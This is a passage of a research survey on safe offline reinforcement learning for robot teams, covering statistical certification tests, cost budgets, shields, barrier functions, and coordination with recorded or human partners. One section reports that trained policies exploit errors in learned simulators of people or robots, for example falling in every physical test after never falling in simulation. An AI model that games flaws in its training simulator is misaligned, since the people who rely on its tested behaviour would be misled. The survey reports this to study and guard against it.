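In Chain World, three agents each choose between two actions and advance along a chain of ten states only when they all choose the same one. In a modified blackjack game, two players draw a card only if both want one. In level-based foraging, two players collect food and sometimes have to lift it together. In Chain World and blackjack, the constraint was on agreement between the players, and in foraging it was on the return. Zorzi and colleagues set the required levels by hand so that, for example, only one blackjack candidate was reliable. The baseline picked the candidate with the highest estimated return and skipped the test.

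| Game | δ | Episodes per dataset | With the test | Baseline without the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain World | 0.15 | 20 to 2,000 | No unreliable policy; a policy in about 25% of runs with only 20 episodes | Unreliable policy in 10–25% of runs |
| Blackjack | 0.05 | 10 to 10,000 | About 5,000 episodes before it regularly returned a policy | Often chose an unreliable policy |
| Foraging | 0.05 | 10 to 10,000 | No unreliable policy; about 5,000 episodes needed; a policy in about 75% of runs with 10,000 | Unreliable choices ended at about 5,000 episodes |

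The test made mistakes only in blackjack, where it occasionally passed a bad policy when the dataset was very small and the algorithm used Student's bound. It made no mistakes with the Bernstein bound. Without the partner types and the model, the same procedure almost never returned a policy, so the doubly robust estimate was essential.

In foraging, the baseline became reliable once it had enough data, because the constraint and the reward were the same. The test is more valuable when the two conflict, as safety and speed do in a warehouse.

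The experiments give limited support for the guaranteed error rate. The foraging results come from about 30 runs for each dataset size. Even 30 runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, twice the chosen δ, so the 5 per cent limit depends on the theory. No humans took part, and every partner followed a fixed policy from the list given to the algorithm.

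### What the log has to contain

The test works only if the old policy varied its behaviour. In blackjack and foraging, Zorzi and colleagues varied how often the old policy took random actions. When the rate was below 30 per cent, the algorithm rarely or never returned a policy. Thomas and colleagues note the same need in the diabetes example, where the algorithm could not evaluate any other pair of settings if the patient always used the same one.

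To evaluate a policy that differs clearly from the old one, a statistical test needs records of different behaviour. If the old robots never crossed at full speed, reweighting their episodes cannot show what would happen at full speed. Thomas and colleagues therefore require candidate policies to use only actions that had some chance of appearing in the data. Collecting varied records is awkward in safety-critical work, since no operator would let a robot take random actions on three steps out of ten near people. Pessimistic learning can start from a less varied log because it stays close to the old policy.

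The algorithm also needs the probability that the old policy would take each recorded action. A software controller can log these probabilities, but when the old policy was a nurse or a driver, an analyst has to estimate them. Suppose a driver crept forward at 40 per cent of crossings, the analyst estimates 50 per cent, and the new policy would creep forward at 70 per cent. Each creep then gets a weight of 1.4 instead of 1.75, and after ten creeps the weight of the episode is only about a tenth of what it should be. Simão proves guarantees for safe policy improvement when the old policy has to be estimated from the data, as is common in pharmaceutical tests and crop management. The doubly robust estimate of Zorzi and colleagues is not protected against errors in these probabilities unless its model is right.

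Larger problems are also computationally difficult. Zorzi and colleagues calculate the model's predictions exactly, which is feasible for the foraging game's roughly 31,000 state-action combinations. They tried neural networks and another standard approximation instead, but neither worked. All of these tests also concern the average of g over many episodes, which can be good even if one episode includes a grave accident.

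### Certifying the training data

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, apply a statistical test at an earlier stage, to certify the data from which a policy learns. A person compares pairs of short clips and says which looks safer, so the method doesn't require a numerical measure of harm at every step. A neural network learns from these comparisons to score states, and each recorded run gets the average score of its states. The method keeps the runs that score above a threshold and trains a policy to imitate them.

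To choose the threshold, the method draws 200 runs at random from the whole dataset, and someone labels each run unsafe if its harm exceeded a set budget. The method certifies a threshold if these labels show, with δ = 0.1, that at most 25 per cent of the selected runs are unsafe. It tests the top 15 per cent of runs first, then lowers the threshold for as long as the tests succeed. About 30 of the 200 labelled runs fall within that top group, and in a large dataset the group passes only if no more than four of them are unsafe. If it fails, the method still returns a cautious selection but marks it as uncertified.

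The guarantee holds if the 200 runs are a uniform random sample, the answers are correct and the scores were fixed before the draw. It holds even if the scores are bad, although the method then usually fails to certify anything.

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 simulated movement and navigation tasks. It certified four, while the trained policies kept their average harm within budget on 12. When they repeated the random draw thousands of times, false certificates appeared in at most 7.8 per cent of draws, below the permitted 10 per cent. However, the standard is loose because it allows a quarter of the training runs to be unsafe, and the method certified nothing with a limit of 5 per cent.

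Their results also show how easily a user can misread δ. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, fewer than 1 per cent of draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. The guarantee still held because it limits how often false certificates appear among all draws. The guarantee for Seldonian algorithms works the same way. If only ten of the 100 warehouses received a policy, five of those ten policies could be unacceptable without violating δ = 0.05. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend estimating how often the method would certify anything and using that estimate to interpret the certificate.

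Training on mostly safe runs did not always produce a safe policy. On a swimming task, only 14.5 per cent of the selected runs were unsafe, yet the resulting policy averaged a harm score of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even policies that imitated only safe runs exceeded the budget on three of 20 tasks. But when Haroon and Fleming gave the selections from the four certified tasks to a stronger learning method, it stayed within budget in all 36 runs. All the comparisons and answers in these experiments came from the simulator's own harm scores, so nobody has yet shown that human judges would be accurate enough.

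Haroon and Fleming also ran the finished policies and estimated that a single episode had about a 22 per cent chance of exceeding its budget, compared with 63 per cent for a policy that imitated all the data. They regard a bound on a deployed policy as the stronger statement, but it requires running the policy first, whereas the data can be certified before any policy exists.

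## The case for explicit safety limits in training and in operation

The tests in the previous section can screen out a bad policy after training, but they do not help produce a good one, and they have no effect once the robot is moving. Supporters of explicit limits want the agent to seek reward during training only among policies that respect a limit. In operation, they want a separate rule to keep it out of dangerous situations.

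Thomas and colleagues object to treating harm as a penalty within the reward. If an agent earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1,000 for a collision, it gains from any change that brings more than 100 extra deliveries per extra collision. A larger penalty raises that threshold, but enough extra deliveries can still offset a collision.

### Cost budgets

The standard way to write down a limit is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Each step carries a cost as well as a reward, for instance a cost of 1 for every moment above a speed limit. The designer sets a budget B, and the learner has to

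maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ B

Like the statistical tests, the budget applies to an average. A budget of 5 permits a policy whose cost is 0 in 95 runs out of 100 and 100 in each of the other five. The budget also helps only if the recorded cost captures the harm. A later section examines whether it does.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce the budget by putting a price on cost and letting training set the price. They spread the budget over the steps as an allowance, and the agent learns from

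reward − λ × (cost − allowance)

where λ is the price. In most of their experiments it takes one of five values between 0 and 5. After every ten training steps, the algorithm shifts towards the prices under which the current policy scores worst. A policy that is over budget scores worst at a high price, so it comes under pressure to cut its cost. One that is under budget tends to face a low price and can pursue reward.

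One study compared nine methods, including its own, on eight simulated tasks in which a ball, a car, a drone or a four-legged robot had to run or circle within set bounds. With a tight cost limit of 5, the study's own method was the only one whose average cost stayed within the limit on all eight tasks. Imitating only the safe recordings exceeded the limit on seven.

One of the eight successes, the drone's running task, is doubtful. Its average cost over three training runs was 0.68 of the budget, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, two runs must have had costs near zero and the third about twice the budget. An operator would deploy only one policy, and the one from the third run would exceed the budget even though the average does not. The convergence proof also concerns a mixture of the policies from all training rounds, whereas the experiments kept only the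 last one.

When Chemingui and colleagues raised the cost limit from 5 to 40 on the ball's running task, the reward doubled and the cost rose from zero to about 28. This is consistent with the formula, but it means that whoever sets the limit is deciding how much harm to accept.

### Safety ahead of reward

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, put the objectives in a strict order. Their method first trains a policy to minimise cost while staying close to the recorded behaviour, then fine-tunes the same network for reward. Fine-tuning could undo what the first phase taught, so the second phase keeps a penalty on cost that increases when the estimated cost exceeds the budget.

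The priority order can have more than two levels. In a driving simulator, Yang and colleagues ranked crashes first, speeding second and reward last, and then swapped the first two. Training met both limits in either order. For comparison, they trained an ordinary offline learner on a weighted sum of reward, crashes and speeding. They tried crash weights from 10 to 5,000 times the weight on speeding. None gave satisfactory results, and raising the weight did not reliably reduce violations. This is good evidence that penalties are hard to set by hand, although it comes from one simulated driving task.

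On 12 other simulated tasks with a single cost, LexiSafe always stayed within budget, as did two of the five earlier methods in the comparison. LexiSafe earned slightly more reward than the better of those two, but it used on average 65 per cent of the budget in one group of tasks and 50 per cent in the other, while the earlier method used about 15 and 23 per cent. Yang and colleagues regard the size of a cost as irrelevant once it is within budget. That is reasonable for a speed limit, but if the cost counts collisions, most managers would prefer the policy with fewer collisions and slightly less reward.

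Yang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy from the safety phase exceeds the budget by at most a margin that shrinks with more data. The proof does not cover the policy after fine-tuning, which is the one an operator would deploy. It also assumes that the data cover everything the policy might do. The amount of data needed grows with the fourth power of the effective task length, 1/(1 − discount), so raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.995 requires 16 times as much data.

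### Shields built from the records

A budget limits the total cost of a run, while a shield blocks individual actions, usually as the agent is about to take them. Most shields need a model of every part of the environment that matters for safety. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from a fixed dataset instead. The user has to specify which states are unsafe, which states are targets, and which transitions are possible, and the transition probabilities come from the data.

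The method counts how often each action led from one state to another and puts a margin around each frequency:

margin = √( ln(2/δ′) / 2N )

N is the number of times the action appears in that state, and δ′ is the permitted risk of error, δ, divided by the number of possible transitions. With probability 1 − δ, all the true probabilities lie within their margins. For every state and action, the method then uses the least favourable probabilities within the margins to calculate the chance of reaching a target without passing through an unsafe state, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the action if the chance of failure is below a threshold θ.

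Suppose a warehouse model has 1,000 possible transitions and δ is 0.1, the value used in the experiments. One per cent of the recorded full-speed crossings ended in a collision, and the rest reached the loading area safely.

| Recorded crossings in this state | Margin | Worst-case collision probability | Allowed at θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.22 | 23% | No |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 8% | Yes |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 3% | Yes |

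Unlike a pessimistic value estimate, the result is a probability that an operator can read and challenge. But the formula needs about 500 million collision-free records of crossing in a given state to show that crossing there meets the earlier limit of one collision in 10,000. Galesloot and colleagues chose it for its simplicity and note that tighter formulas exist. A bound designed for rare events would need roughly 90,000 such records.

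Applying the shield while computing the policy keeps blocked actions out of the finished policy. The underlying algorithm is a form of safe policy improvement that falls back on the old policy wherever records are scarce. The shield also removes unsafe actions from the old policy, which partly answers the objection that a cautious learner inherits the bad behavior recorded in its data.

Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the allowed actions meet the threshold. But the shield ignores risks already taken, so the risk over a whole run can exceed θ. If θ is 0.01, the shield allows every crossing with a collision risk just under 1 per cent, provided that the robot could behave perfectly safely afterwards. A robot that takes 100 such crossings has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one collision.

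Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield on randomly generated problems, a boat near a waterfall, a slippery grid with holes, and a small Pacman maze with two ghosts. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce, and with large datasets the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally. At every dataset size in the maze, the ten worst shielded runs did better on average than the typical unshielded run. On the slippery grid, shielded policies almost never had a negative return, which in these tasks would indicate a risk of entering an unsafe state.

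The ghosts are the only other agents in these tests, and they move at random whatever the learner does. The method treats them as part of the environment. A warehouse shield built this way would treat a walking person as a moving hazard with a fixed pattern of behavior.

### Barrier functions

A *control barrier function* sets a limit that tightens as danger approaches. It assigns each state a number h, which is zero or more in safe states and negative in dangerous ones. The agent may take an action only if

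h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(state)

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1, unrelated to the discount in earlier sections. If h starts at or above zero and every step meets the condition, h never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 metres from a person, and h is the distance between them minus 2. At 6 metres, h is 4. With γ = 0.25, h must be at least 3 after the next step, then 2.25, then about 1.7. The robot can keep approaching, but more and more slowly. With γ = 1, it could cover all 4 metres in one step.

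The guarantee requires that a permitted action always exists. A heavy robot at full speed may have none, because its brakes can't slow it enough. The function therefore has to take speed into account. Huang (2024), in *Diffusion Models for Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints*, defines an agent as safe when its distance from every neighbour is at least

V² / (2b) + minimum gap

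where V is the relative speed and b the braking deceleration.

Huang gives each agent its own barrier function, which takes in the agent's state and those of its neighbours. A single function for the whole team would have to cover a number of joint states that grows exponentially with the number of agents. The barrier functions guide a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in small steps. This model generates plans as sequences of future states, and a second network infers the actions that lead from each state to the next. Huang claims better safety and higher rewards than earlier methods but reports no violation figures, and the experiments section contains only a note that it is being redesigned.

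Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) report results for a similar design in *Individual Control Barrier Functions-Guided Diffusion Model for Safe Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They train the barrier functions together with the diffusion model. Plans that break the barrier condition increase the training error, which pushes the model towards safer plans. In the game Simple Spread, agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In the other tasks, several agents each control part of one simulated robot, which must not exceed a speed limit. The table gives the cost for some of the tasks, scaled so that 1 is the permitted limit, with the scaled reward in brackets.

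| Task and quality of data | MA-TD3BC | OMAR | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, expert | 3.30 (1.08) | 5.50 (1.35) | 0.00 (1.11) |
| Simple Spread, medium | 2.10 (0.71) | 2.50 (0.65) | 0.00 (0.88) |
| Simple Spread, random | 0.00 (0.23) | 1.50 (0.49) | 0.00 (0.56) |
| Two-agent ant, medium | 1.45 (0.41) | 0.35 (0.18) | 0.80 (0.60) |
| Four-agent ant, good | 1.95 (0.70) | 0.25 (0.15) | 0.64 (0.99) |

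The new method stayed within the limit on all 13 tasks and had the lowest or joint-lowest cost on 11. The comparison favors the new method, since neither of the other methods was designed for safety. Guo and colleagues say they found no established safe method for offline teams to compare it with.

Their barrier is also weaker than the condition above suggests, because training turns the condition into a penalty and nothing in operation blocks a plan that violates it. Guo and colleagues leave certified safety to future work and suggest adding a component that verifies plans. The learned system also controls every agent in these tasks, whereas a warehouse robot can apply a barrier condition only to its own movements and not to those of a pedestrian.

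### How far to stay from a walking person

For a robot near people, a limit in operation often comes down to a distance. The robot must be able to stop before a person reaches it, so the required separation is

person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + stopping distance + margin

Suppose the robot takes 0.5 seconds to detect a person and start braking, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. The person walks straight towards it at 1.6 metres per second, and the margin for sensor error is 0.3 metres. At 2 metres per second, the robot travels 1 metre before it starts to brake, then takes 1 second and another 1 metre to stop. The person covers 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 metres in those 1.5 seconds. With the margin, the total is 2.4 + 1 + 1 + 0.3 = 4.7 metres.

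| Robot speed (m/s) | Separation if the person walks towards it (m) | Separation if the person stands still (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Huang's formula has no term for reaction time, during which the two would close another 1.8 metres at the highest speed.

Setting this kind of limit requires no reward, no value estimate and almost no data. An engineer can measure the robot's braking and check the calculation, and a simple controller can enforce the limit regardless of what action the learned policy outputs. Many supporters of explicit limits favour them mainly for this reason. But about half of the 4.7 metres depends on what the person does.

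### The freezing robot

If the engineer assumes the worst, the robot may never move. With the figures above, the robot must stop, whatever its speed, when anyone is within 1.1 metres, so it would stand still all day beside a busy packing table. Planning ahead makes this worse, because a person who may walk in any direction could be anywhere within 8 metres after five seconds. A planner that must keep its whole path clear of all those places will find no path once a few people are about, even if there is plenty of room to pass, which roboticists call the *freezing robot problem*.

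On the slippery grid with little data, the shielded policies of Galesloot and colleagues avoided the holes but never reached the goal. In Simple Spread with random data, MA-TD3BC had no collisions but earned less than half the reward of either of the other two methods. Guo and colleagues suggest that its agents may have avoided collisions because they failed to reach the landmarks.

An alternative is to predict what people will do. If the robot expects a person to stop at the edge of the aisle, it needs only 2.3 metres at full speed instead of 4.7, but that is not enough if the person keeps walking. The limit is then only as good as the prediction, which an offline system has to learn from the same records as its policy. Huang's barrier condition includes a term for how an agent's neighbours move, which the method estimates from successive records. Errors in the data therefore also affect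 the safety limit that was meant to guard against them.

Galesloot and colleagues' margins offer a compromise because they cover the worst case only within the range that the data support. More data narrow this range and allow more actions. This helps as long as partners behave as they did in the records. If they change, a large dataset gives the shield a narrow range based on their old behaviour.

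Defenders of limits reply that the robot can slow down, since at 0.5 metres per second it needs less than half the distance that it needs at 2. They add that it can plan only as far ahead as it takes to stop, then check again a moment later. Both measures work only if stopping is safe, which it usually is in a warehouse aisle but not in a motorway lane. A controller that stops giving insulin can also harm the patient.

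Another response is to relax the limit when no action meets it. Galesloot and colleagues then allow the action that comes closest to the threshold, along with any that are nearly as good. The agent can still act, but their guarantee assumes that an acceptable action always exists, so it does not hold in those states. Guo and colleagues loosen the barrier condition early in generating a plan and tighten it towards the end, because strict limits throughout can trap the model in poor plans.

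The last reply is that people also try to avoid collisions. People in a crowd step aside for one another, and some will probably make room for a robot that edges forward. The robot can rely on this safely only if it can predict how people respond to its own movements, and logs from a more cautious robot may contain few examples of people responding to one that edges forward.

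## The case that coordination needs interaction

Supporters of interaction argue that agents learn to work together only by adjusting to each other, as when a robot edges forward and a person steps aside. Agents that train together online do this automatically, because each can respond when another's behaviour changes what it experiences. Each offline learner instead improves its policy against recordings of partners that do not react. A statistical test or a safety limit may stop the resulting team from doing harm, but it does not teach the team to work together.

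### Agreeing on a strategy

*A Model-Based Solution to the Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Coordination Problem* (Barde, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) divides coordination into two problems. Most team tasks have several good solutions, so the agents must all pick the same one (*strategy agreement*). They must then adjust to one another until it works well (*strategy fine-tuning*). For example, two robots that meet head-on in an aisle must agree on which side to pass, and then each must move over far enough to allow for the other's width and speed.

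Barde and colleagues show the first problem in a game where two agents each go left or right and earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The researchers made three datasets that differ only in the habits of the recorded players.

| Dataset | Agent 1 goes right | Agent 2 goes right | Average reward in the data | Reward when each agent imitates its own records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 75% | 75% | 0.62 | 1 |
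| Neutral | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Unfavourable | 25% | 75% | 0.38 | 0 |

Every dataset contains all four joint actions, so a learner can work out the value of each one exactly, and extrapolation error does not contribute to the failure. In the unfavourable case, each trained agent always takes its own most common recorded action, so one always goes left and the other always goes right.

A more sophisticated method, MAIQL, learns values for the whole team and then uses the weighted imitation that Lee and colleagues found more reliable for teams. It also scored 0 on the unfavourable data. A simplified example shows why. Out of 16 typical rounds, the agents go left-right in nine, right-left in one, left-left in three and right-right in three. If each successful round (left-left or right-right) counts ten times, agent 1 has a weight of 9 + 30 = 39 for left and 1 + 30 = 31 for right. Agent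 2 has 39 for right and 31 for left. Because the successes are split evenly between the two solutions, giving them more weight adds equally to left and right, and each agent still favours the direction it took more often in the failed rounds.

A single learner that controlled both agents scored 1 on all three datasets. A designer could also impose a convention, such as always passing on the right. The need to agree on a strategy is therefore a fairly weak argument for interaction if one operator owns all the robots.

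Fine-tuning is harder to solve through central control. Barde and colleagues split a simulated four-legged robot among four agents, one per leg. In the harder version, only one agent senses the robot's heading and speed. Teams trained with the usual offline methods ran in circles because that agent never learned to correct the other three legs. Even when every agent sensed everything, one learner controlling all four legs did only about as well as separate learners.

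### Answering recorded partners

Tilbury, Formanek and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Failure in Cooperative Offline MARL*, trace coordination failure to a common training rule that they call *best response under data*. To improve one agent, the rule takes that agent's action from its current policy and its teammates' actions from the log. The agent therefore learns to respond well to how its teammates used to act, even though their policies are changing too. Taking every agent's action from the current policies instead has worked poorly offline, probably because learning is then no longer tied to the data.

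Suppose two agents choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and the reward is x × y. The best outcomes are 1 and 1 or −1 and −1. Agent 1 ought to raise x when its teammate's present y is positive and lower it when y is negative. Under the rule, it looks at the log instead:

change in x = step size × average recorded y

change in y = step size × average recorded x

In an example from Tilbury and colleagues, the records are spread evenly over the whole range, and by chance x averages −0.02 and y averages 0.04. Training therefore always raises x and lowers y. If both agents start at 0.5, their reward is 0.25. After 50 updates with a step size of 1, x has reached its limit of 1 and y has fallen to 0.5 − 50 × 0.02 = −0.5, so the reward is −0.5. More training lowers the reward to −1, the worst possible.

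The same method would have reached a reward of 1 if the two averages had shared a sign. The outcome depends on the signs of these tiny averages, even though the data cover the whole range and the learner knows the reward function exactly. When Tilbury and colleagues ran the rule online with a large store of old data, the agents also took poor paths, but they eventually reached a high reward by learning from new experience.

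The risk depends on how strongly the actions interact. If the reward is x + y, each agent should go higher whatever the other did in the log. Suppose instead that two robots carry a long shelf between them and have to match speeds, so that the reward is −(x − y)². If the log averages 1.0 metres per second for the first and 1.4 for the second, each learns to match the other's average. The first then drives at 1.4 and the second at 1.0, so their speeds still differ by 0.4 metres per second.

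### When more varied data make things worse

Tilbury and colleagues' hardest game, *Twin Peaks*, has the reward

−A(x² + y²) − B(xy)² + Cxy

With A = 1, B = 4 and C = 5, the reward is highest when both actions are √((C − 2A)/2B) = √(3/8) ≈ 0.61, or both are −0.61. Under best response under data, agent 1 stops learning at

x = C·m / (2A + 2B(m² + v))

where m is the average of its teammate's recorded actions and v their variance. Agent 2 does the same with the records of agent 1. Suppose the data are centred exactly on the optimum, so m = 0.61. With no variance, x = 3.06/5 = 0.61, which is correct. With a variance of 1, x = 3.06/13 = 0.24.

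| Variance of the recorded actions | Action each agent learns | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The term −B(xy)² penalizes a large x whenever y is large. A varied log contains some very large values of y, so agent 1 learns to keep x small, even though its current teammate would never choose a y that large. If the data are centred on zero, both agents learn to choose zero, no matter how many records there are.

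The statistical tests described earlier need varied logs to estimate what a new policy would do, but in Twin Peaks the same variety spoils the training. The training rule causes this failure, so an operator could still use a varied log to test a policy trained in another way. Tilbury and colleagues acknowledge that their games have two agents, a single step and a known reward. The games prove that this failure can happen with perfect coverage, but they don't show how often it happens in traffic or on a hospital ward.

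### Practising without new data

If stale partners cause the problem, a learner might fix it by making its training data resemble what the team does now. Tilbury and colleagues do this by choosing which records to learn from. Their method gives each record a priority of

max( exp(−α·d²), ε )

where d is the distance between the recorded joint action and the one the agents would take now, and ε is a small minimum. Suppose the agents now choose 0.5 and 0.5, and α is 5. A record of 0.4 and 0.6 is at distance 0.2 and gets a priority of 0.82, while a record of −0.5 and 0.5 is at distance 1 and gets 0.007. The learner sees the nearby record about 120 times as often, unless ε is larger than 0.007. With this change, training found the optimum in Twin Peaks at every variance they tried. They also report that it helped conservative Q-learning on a simulated running robot with two agents. A good measure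 of distance is hard to find when actions have many dimensions, however, and no choice of priorities can supply a joint action that the log lacks.

Barde and colleagues let the agents practise together inside a *world model*, a simulator learned from the log. Their method, MOMA-PPO, works as follows:

- Seven networks learn to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends, given the present state and everyone's actions. The method keeps the best five.
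- Each practice run starts from a recorded state. All the agents act with their current policies, and the networks predict what happens.
- The more the networks disagree, the more the method deducts from the reward. If they disagree too much, the run stops.
- An ordinary online algorithm trains the agents on these runs, and the cycle repeats with the new policies.

The deductions are a form of pessimism, so the method uses an idea from the rival view. In the left-right game, the method scored 1 on all three datasets. The next table gives results for the four-legged robot, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is expert behaviour.

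| Recorded behaviour | All agents sense everything: best other method | MOMA-PPO | Only one agent senses heading: best other method | MOMA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 1.10 | 1.29 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Mixed, from a whole training run | 1.33 | 1.42 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Expert | 1.26 | 1.49 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Practice in the world model improved the score in every row, though each score is an average of only three training runs. When agents could sense only part of the robot, expert recordings gave the worst result, well below random recordings. Barde and colleagues explain that the world model needs broad data to simulate varied behaviour, and expert recordings contain few stumbles. The medium recordings averaged 0.80, so even the winning team did worse than the controller it had learned from, which had sensed the whole robot.

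Barde and colleagues also trained MAIQL offline and then let its agents interact in the true simulator. For agents with limited senses trained on the mixed data, the score fell from 0.18 to −0.07. They suspect that algorithms designed for fixed data become unstable when the data keep changing. Interaction therefore helps a team only if the learning method can use it.

*CODA* (Hedman, Tessera and colleagues, 2026) generates the practice data directly. It trains a diffusion model on recorded runs of the whole team. As the model generates a run, CODA shifts the actions towards those the current policies would take, and it generates new runs as the policies change. CODA solved both the product game and Twin Peaks. Training on data generated without regard to the current policies did not solve Twin Peaks, even when the generator favoured high rewards.

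On simulated robots, the benefit was less clear. With good recordings, a two-agent runner scored about 7,200 whether it was trained with CODA, with unguided generated data or with no generated data. With poor recordings, it scored about 2,700 with unguided data and about 700 with CODA. Hedman and colleagues suggest that as the policies improve, poor recordings can no longer support the runs those policies would produce.

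None of these remedies gathers new experience. They are based on the view that agents need to practise together but can do so using a fixed log. This is plausible for robots under one owner if the log is broad enough. But a robot that works among people needs practice partners that behave like people.

### Agents that had only met themselves

People bring their own strategies, so the robot has to recognise those strategies and adapt to them. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a test for this from the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and serve it, which earns both of them 20 points. The test has five kitchens, including one so cramped that the cooks easily collide and another that separates them so that neither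 can serve a soup alone.

Agents often train by *self-play*, in which they play copies of themselves. This method has produced champions at Go, and it is fairly safe in competitive games because an opponent's mistake only helps the agent. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when its opponent errs. In the cooperative version, the agent expects 8 because it assumes its partner will play perfectly, but the partner errs and both get 1.

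Carroll and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The first trained by self-play, the second with a varying population of other agents, and the third with a simulated person, a network that imitated human players. They had recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, and used half of the data to train this network and the other half to train a second simulated person for testing. The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies but far worse with the second simulated person. The agents that had trained with a simulated person did much better than the self-play agents in this test.

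Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five kitchens with one kind of agent, for 400 time steps per game. The agent trained with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as its better rival in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant against both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, a person paired with this agent outscored two people playing together.

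The gap was smaller than in simulation, and Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned to work around the agents' habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, self-play agents usually went round in only one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way. In a game this wastes a few seconds, but in a warehouse aisle, preventing accidents would depend on the person's reflexes.

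This result supports learning through interaction only when the partners are the right ones. The self-play agents had interacted far more than any log could record, but they learned conventions that nobody else shared. The better agent's advantage came from a small, fixed set of human recordings. That agent also practised in an exact copy of the kitchen, whereas a warehouse operator would not have an exact copy of the warehouse.

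### Human trials since then

Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that practice in a wide enough range of situations might substitute for human data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They first trained a set of self-play agents in thousands of computer-generated kitchens, and kept early versions of these agents as less skilled partners. A new agent then practised with all of them in varied kitchens. It also learned to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

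In their trial, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in random order, for 200 time steps each, in two of the original kitchens. The new agent had the highest average score in both kitchens, and its lead was statistically significant. It had not trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five agents had trained in both. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less obstructive than the others.

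Each agent needed three billion steps of simulated practice. That is easy in a game that a computer can run tens of thousands of times faster than a person can play it. For a hospital ward or a warehouse floor, someone would first have to build a simulator accurate enough for the practice to carry over to the real setting.

A team's score can also hide which partner is adapting. In one Overcooked study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), when people played with an AI agent, their scores stayed about the same from game to game, but the people made a growing share of the deliveries. When two people played together, their scores rose as they worked out a shared strategy. For safety, it would help to count collisions as well as delivered soups, as the test interface in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) does.

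Research on cooperation with people often uses simulated people for testing too. Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, report that their agents beat earlier ones when paired with varied artificial partners and with models of human players. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes driving agents that learned mostly from 20 billion steps of self-play. Adding only 30 minutes to three hours of human driving data made them much more compatible with human drivers. However, the tests used replayed recordings and simple simulated drivers in place of people, and a replayed driver keeps to the recorded path whatever the agent does. Carroll and colleagues' trial gives reason for caution about such tests, because the differences between agents shrank when real people replaced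 the model.

### Simulated people come from records too

Defenders of records can fairly reply that a simulated person is also built from fixed data. During training, the agent will do things that no recorded partner did, so the simulated person's reactions to them will be extrapolations. If an error in those reactions favours the agent, the agent will learn to exploit it, much as ordinary value learning picks the action with the most inflated estimate. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own human models. In two of their kitchens the model was poor, and the agent trained with it had little or no advantage. A planning agent that relied on an inaccurate human model got stuck in loops.

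The clearest recent example, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), involves a robot without a partner. It examines simulators trained on 10,000 recorded rows of a four-legged robot's walking, none of which included a fall. The simulators predicted other recordings accurately. During training in these simulators, policies fell in at most 0.2 per cent of episodes, but they fell in all 80 episodes of physics-based tests. The policies had moved into states and commands far from the data, where the simulators had not learned to predict falls. An uncertainty penalty similar to the one in MOMA-PPO did not solve the problem by itself. Similarly, if a simulated pedestrian is learned from logs without collisions, the robot may never hit it in simulation, even with actions that would cause a collision in reality.

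Accuracy on held-out recordings is therefore a poor guide to whether a simulator is fit for training. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) makes this distinction for human models used in robot training. It also separates models that react to the robot from those that act regardless of it. A robot can learn mutual adjustment only with a model that reacts to it, but training can also exploit those reactions.

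Conversational agents also succeed at quite different rates with off-the-shelf simulated users than with real ones, according to *MIMESIS* (2026), because the simulated users distort how hard the task is. Its remedy is a user model trained on human conversations. Agents trained with this model did better with all nine user models that were not used in their training, but those nine were also simulated.

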